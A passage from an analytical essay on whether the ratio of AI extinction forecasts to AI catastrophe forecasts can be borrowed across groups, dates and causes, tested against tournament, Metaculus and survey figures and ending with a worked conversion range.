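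The physical layout of a question might have a similar effect. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts marked several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. A forecaster marking extinction and catastrophe on such a line might do the same. If the marks were at one third and two thirds, the ratio would be 0.5 regardless of what the forecaster believed.

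Grilo's proposal could have the same problem. He wanted the tournament to include a series of questions about surviving populations, from 10% of humanity down to a ten-millionth. If these were written as conditional questions, there would be seven stages. A forecaster with no idea what would happen might answer 50% at every stage, and the product would be 0.5^7, or about 0.008. With three stages, the same answers would give 0.125.

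Stan Pinsent, another commenter, suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. A forecaster who gave 1% to extinction and 5% to catastrophe would be told that this implies a 20% chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, and could change either number if that seemed absurd. The check would also catch ratios above 1 and provide a second, direct measurement of the ratio to compare with the first.

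### When a share of experts looks like a probability

Some questions, like those used in reciprocal scoring, ask people to forecast other people's opinions, so the answer may not be the forecaster's own probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted what share of its members would say, in 2030, that each scenario for AI progress best matched reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. In 2025 the institute announced these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected.

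Two forecasters can both expect 23% of a panel to call progress rapid, but for different reasons. One thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and that the panel will be unanimous about whatever happens. The other is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, 28% slow and the rest moderate. If asked instead for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most popular answer, the first would say 23% and the second would say zero.

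The mistake matters for anyone who multiplies conditional forecasts. The panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100, given rapid progress, was 10%. Multiplying this by 23% gives the contribution of rapid progress to the total risk (2.3 percentage points) only if 23% is the probability of rapid progress, which it isn't for the second forecaster.

Ratios between shares of respondents can also mislead. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance, according to Portfolio. Dividing 26% by 51% gives 0.51, which is the proportion of researchers who gave at least 25% among those who gave at least 10%. It could be mistaken for a ratio between a graver outcome and a lesser one, but both figures concern the same outcome.

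## Testing the ratios as conversion factors

We can test a conversion factor by taking a ratio from one set of forecasts, multiplying it by the catastrophe estimate in another, and comparing the result with the extinction estimate those forecasters actually gave. The catastrophe estimate cancels, so the error depends only on the ratios:

converted extinction ÷ stated extinction = borrowed ratio ÷ forecasters' own ratio

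If the borrowed ratio is three times the forecasters' own, using it to convert their catastrophe estimate gives three times their actual extinction estimate, however likely they think a catastrophe is. Converting from extinction to catastrophe with the same ratio gives a third of their actual catastrophe estimate.

The tests below use the tournament medians that Hadshar reports and the experts' medians for all causes from the Forecasting Research Institute. They compare groups, so they don't show how well a ratio would carry over from one person to another. The calculations use unrounded ratios.

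| Ratio taken from | Applied to | Converted extinction | Stated extinction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI by 2100 (0.25) | Superforecasters, AI by 2100 | 0.53% | 0.38% | 1.4 times too high |
| Experts, AI by 2050 (0.22) | Superforecasters, AI by 2050 | 0.16% | 0.03% | 5.4 times too high |
| Experts, AI by 2030 (0.06) | Superforecasters, AI by 2030 | 0.0006% | 0.0001% | 5.7 times too high |
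| Superforecasters, AI by 2100 (0.18) | Same group, AI by 2050 | 0.13% | 0.03% | 4.3 times too high |
| Superforecasters, AI by 2100 (0.18) | Same group, AI by 2030 | 0.0018% | 0.0001% | 18 times too high |
| Superforecasters, AI by 2100 (0.18) | Their top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.32% | 0.088% | 3.7 times too high |
| Experts, AI by 2100 (0.25) | Their top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.75% | 0.24% | 3.1 times too high |
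| Superforecasters, nuclear war by 2100 (0.019) | Same group, AI by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.38% | 9.6 times too low |
| Experts, all causes by 2100 (0.30) | Superforecasters, all causes by 2100 | 2.7% | 1% | 2.7 times too high |

The experts' ratio works well for the superforecasters' 2100 forecasts but is more than five times too high for 2050 and 2030. The same two groups answered all three pairs of questions in the same tournament. Checking only the 2100 forecasts would have given little reason to expect such large errors at the other dates.

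Forecasters who give similar catastrophe estimates can still have different ratios. The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a catastrophe median only 15% below the whole group's, but multiplying it by the group's ratio of extinction to catastrophe gives an extinction estimate 3.7 times their actual median.

Conversion should at least be more accurate than copying the other source's extinction estimate unchanged. Copying the experts' 3% for 2100 would overstate the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 7.9, so conversion's error of 1.4 is a large improvement. For the top superforecasters, copying the whole group's 0.38% gives an error of 4.3, and conversion is barely more accurate. Between nuclear war and AI, conversion is less accurate than copying, because it corrects for differences in how likely a catastrophe is but not in how deadly it would be. Using the superforecasters'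 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war as their AI estimate gives a figure 5.1 times too low, while the converted estimate is 9.6 times too low.

### Tests with other sources

The 2008 Oxford survey has almost the same endpoints as the tournament, and its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%. Multiplying the billion-death median by the tournament experts' ratio gives an extinction estimate of 1.25%, and using the superforecasters' ratio gives 0.9%. The survey's actual extinction median is 4 times the first estimate and 5.6 times the second. The survey asked only about superintelligent AI, which may explain much of the error.

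One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks for a severity ratio directly, as the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. A 95% fall is not extinction, so we can compare the series' answers only with one another, not with the tournament's ratios. In October 2024, Metaculus users put the probability at 65% for an AI catastrophe and 8% for a biological one. Another page in the series gives their figure for a nuclear catastrophe as 5%. Using the nuclear ratio for AI would therefore give an answer 13 times too low, which is similar to the tournament's 9.6-fold error.

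The platform's ratio for AI also changed quickly. The Metaculus forecast fell from 65% in October 2024 to 57% in December and 30% in September 2025. Using the October ratio eleven months later would have overstated the platform's forecast by a factor of 2.2, although the question was the same. The number of forecasters rose from 230 to 309 between December and September, so some of the decline may be due to new participants.

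The older pair of Metaculus forecasts described earlier gives a ratio of 0.48, which we can test on a more recent catastrophe estimate. Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100. By June 2026, 468 Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe at 25%. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5% chance of an AI catastrophe. Applying the old ratio to this gives a 3.6% chance that 95% of people die. The directly forecast ratio of 30% gives 2.3%, so the old ratio's result is too high by a factor of 1.6. However, these forecasts date from different years and may come from different users.

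Carlsmith's ratio can be tested on the seven individual reviewers listed earlier. Multiplying a reviewer's probability of a trillion dollars of damage by Carlsmith's ratio of 0.38 predicts that reviewer's probability of existential catastrophe. The errors range from a factor of 1.05 for Tarsney to almost 80 for Thorstad, with a median of 2, and six of the seven are below 4. Using Carlsmith's final estimate of 5.1% for every reviewer instead would give a median error of a factor of 8.6. The ratio was a helpful guide for most of these reviewers, but Thorstad could not have been identified as the exception from the damage estimates alone.

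Greenblatt's ratio of extinction to a 10% catastrophe ranges from 0.25 to 0.55. Applying it to Levin's catastrophe estimate would give an extinction estimate 1.4 to 4 times lower than Levin's own, partly because Levin's also covers outcomes in which a tiny remnant survives.

### What does Hubinger's 10% imply?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Harford that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Hubinger was giving his own estimate, not Anthropic's, and he later said that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

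He gave no probability for a 10% catastrophe. Dividing his 10% by the tournament's ratios produces these figures:

| Borrowed ratio | Value | Implied probability of a 10% catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2100 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Experts, 2050 | 0.22 | 45% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Experts, 2030 | 0.06 | 175% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.04 | 243% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01 | 1,000% |

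Three of the six results are impossible because they put the probability of catastrophe above 100%. To stay within that limit, Hubinger's own ratio must be above 0.10, and the ratios that produce the impossible results are all lower. Those results therefore don't show that he is wrong or incoherent. They show that he must think an AI catastrophe within the decade is more likely to end in extinction than those medians imply.

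The possible results aren't necessarily right either. A borrowed ratio of 0.25 gives 40% whether Hubinger's real answer is 12% or 80%. He also said "more than" 10%, so each figure in the table is a minimum. If he had 20% in mind, the result from the superforecasters' ratio for 2100, which had looked reasonable, would rise to an impossible 112%.

The dates also don't match, because Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, between two of the tournament's dates. The ratio for that year therefore has to be interpolated. If the experts' probabilities of extinction and of catastrophe both rise linearly from 2030 to 2050, the ratio for 2036 is 0.20 and the implied chance of a catastrophe is 51%. If both rise exponentially, the ratio is 0.09 and the implied chance is 117%. Whether the conversion gives a possible answer depends on how the experts think the probabilities rise between those dates, which nobody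 asked them.

Hubinger is mainly concerned about future superintelligent systems, which he says researchers don't yet have a plan to align. If he thinks, like Levin, that such a system would either be contained or kill almost everyone, his ratio might be 0.78 or higher. An extinction probability of 10% would then put his probability of a 10% catastrophe between 10% and 13%. But he may also expect AI to help people start wars or pandemics that leave most of humanity alive, which would raise that probability. His statement implies only that he should also put the probability of a 10% catastrophe above 10%.

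### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

So far the tests have taken the forecasts at face value. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody should base policy on them. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with data on similar past events or with a reliable theory. Insurers, for example, have records of car accidents. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters of AI extinction have no such data or theory, so they rely on personal judgement.

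Those judgements vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and that the experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. They conclude that the numbers mostly reflect how much each group "fret[s] about AI". Hinton, whose 10% is among the most quoted estimates, seems to share some of this doubt. According to Harford, he said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

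Even a forecaster with a good record on other questions could greatly overstate the probability of very unlikely events throughout a career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by their scores, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score or about a trillion with the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy.

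Their critics think that even rough probabilities have uses. A product manager at Metaculus, replying in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that explicit forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who consistently predicts AI progress correctly. This is a good reason to record forecasts of AI progress, but it gives less support for using the ratio, since someone could predict every advance in AI correctly and still not know whether a catastrophe would leave survivors.

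The objection also matters more for some uses of a conversion than for others. If we convert Ben's catastrophe estimate into an extinction estimate to understand what he believes, the answer can be right even if his beliefs have no basis, and we can check it by asking him. If we use the result to decide how much a government should spend on preventing extinction, it matters whether Ben is right about the world. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such numbers in public policy, and accept forecasting extinction risk as an academic exercise.

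### Do errors cancel in a ratio?

Someone might reply that a ratio is more reliable than either probability because errors common to both answers cancel. Suppose a forecaster's catastrophe estimate is *a* times what the evidence supports and the extinction estimate is *b* times what it supports. Then:

stated ratio = (b ÷ a) × well-founded ratio

If the forecaster's only error is expecting dangerous AI too soon, *a* and *b* may both be 5, and the ratio stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants' risk forecasts were correlated across topics, which suggests that general pessimism or optimism affects many answers at once.

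The tournament allows a partial test. If most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters comes from factors that affect both questions, the groups should differ much less on the ratio than on either probability. The table shows how many times higher the experts' figure was than the superforecasters'.

| Date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 times | 200 times | 5.7 times |
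| 2050 | 6.8 times | 37 times | 5.4 times |
| 2100 | 5.6 times | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |

The reply holds up well for 2100, where dividing one estimate by the other removes most of the disagreement. Dividing also removes much of the disagreement for 2030, but leaves a difference of a factor of 5.7. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by 10 always counts the same, the ratio accounts for about a sixth of the disagreement over extinction in 2100, a third in 2030 and almost half in 2050.

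The comparison between all superforecasters and their top fifth is less favourable. The two groups disagreed little about catastrophe, so nearly all of their disagreement about extinction remains in the ratio.

Some errors affect extinction estimates much more than catastrophe estimates, so dividing one by the other doesn't cancel them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who never goes below 1%. If the evidence supports 2% for catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction, this forecaster will answer 2% and 1%, which makes the ratio 0.5 instead of 0.05. A scoring rule may encourage such answers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose from the high end of a plausible range. That range is usually proportionally wider for the rarer event.

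The two groups could agree perfectly on the ratio and both be wrong. If both overstated extinction tenfold and catastrophe twofold, both ratios would be five times too high and the test in the table would show no difference. The test can detect only errors that differ between the groups. Experts and superforecasters spent months reading one another's arguments about nanobots, pathogens and people in remote places, and they could easily have made the same mistake about how hard the last survivors would be to kill.

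Agreement in future tournaments may be even weaker evidence for a ratio. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that reciprocal scoring gives later participants a reason to start from the medians already published, because everyone expects everyone else to know them. If a new group gave 12% for AI catastrophe and 3% for AI extinction, it might have reached the old ratio of 0.25 independently or simply started from the published figures.

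Observed AI accidents are unlikely to show soon whether the ratios hold. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology rather than the systems people fear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Scripps News, objects that predictions of extinction from AI can't be proved or disproved. The ratio is especially hard to test because only AI catastrophes could provide the evidence.

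### When a conversion is defensible

Before converting an estimate, we need to know exactly which outcome the forecaster meant, and every case of the graver outcome must also count as a case of the lesser one. Many public estimates don't meet these conditions. For example, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99% or more, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Without a definition of doom, we can't choose a ratio for his estimate.

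The cause, the deadline and any assumptions built into the forecast must match too. Applying a ratio to a different cause or date produced some of the largest errors. Changing one assumption can also more than halve a ratio. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, AI's median share of the total risk is about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The forecasters should also have similar beliefs about the things that determine the ratio. It helps much more to know whether both think an AI system would have a reason to hunt down survivors, and which kinds of disaster they have in mind, than to know that they have similar jobs or catastrophe estimates. The top superforecasters and Carlsmith's reviewers showed that those similarities aren't enough. The forecasts should also have been made at about the same time, because ratios can change quickly, as the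 one on Metaculus did. If the forecaster has said nothing about survivors, the range should be wider.

Since these conditions are never met perfectly, the result should be a range, and the tests give a rough idea of its width. When the endpoints, cause and date all matched, the tournament's estimates for AI by 2100 were off by factors of 1.4 to 3.7, and six of Carlsmith's seven reviewers were within a factor of 4. A range from one quarter of the central figure to four times that figure is therefore a reasonable minimum for similar groups and a distant deadline, though it would have been too narrow for the tournament's 2030 and 2050 forecasts. If the top of the range exceeds the forecaster's catastrophe estimate, the range should stop at that estimate.

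The expert panel's 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, with no assumption about the speed of progress, is a fairly good candidate. The panel used nearly the same definition as the tournament, the same cause and the same date, and both groups consisted of AI experts. The panel's 10% for a world of rapid progress would be a worse choice, because the tournament's ratio doesn't assume rapid progress. Multiplying 5% by the tournament experts' ratio of 0.25 gives 1.25%, and a factor of 4 either way gives a range from about 0.3% to 5%. The conversion could then read:

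In mid-2026 the median AI expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The published results give no probability of extinction. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts' median for AI causing extinction by 2100 (defined to include a population below 5,000) was a quarter of their median for a 10% catastrophe. If the panel's experts have a similar ratio, their estimate of extinction would be about 1%. Their actual answer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 5%. That range is a judgement, not a confidence interval, based on how far off such ratios have been when applied from one group to a similar one.

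The upper end of the range equals the experts' catastrophe estimate, so the conversion does not rule out that they expect every AI catastrophe to end in extinction. At the lower end, about one in sixteen would. The institute could replace the conversion by asking the panel one more question, about extinction.
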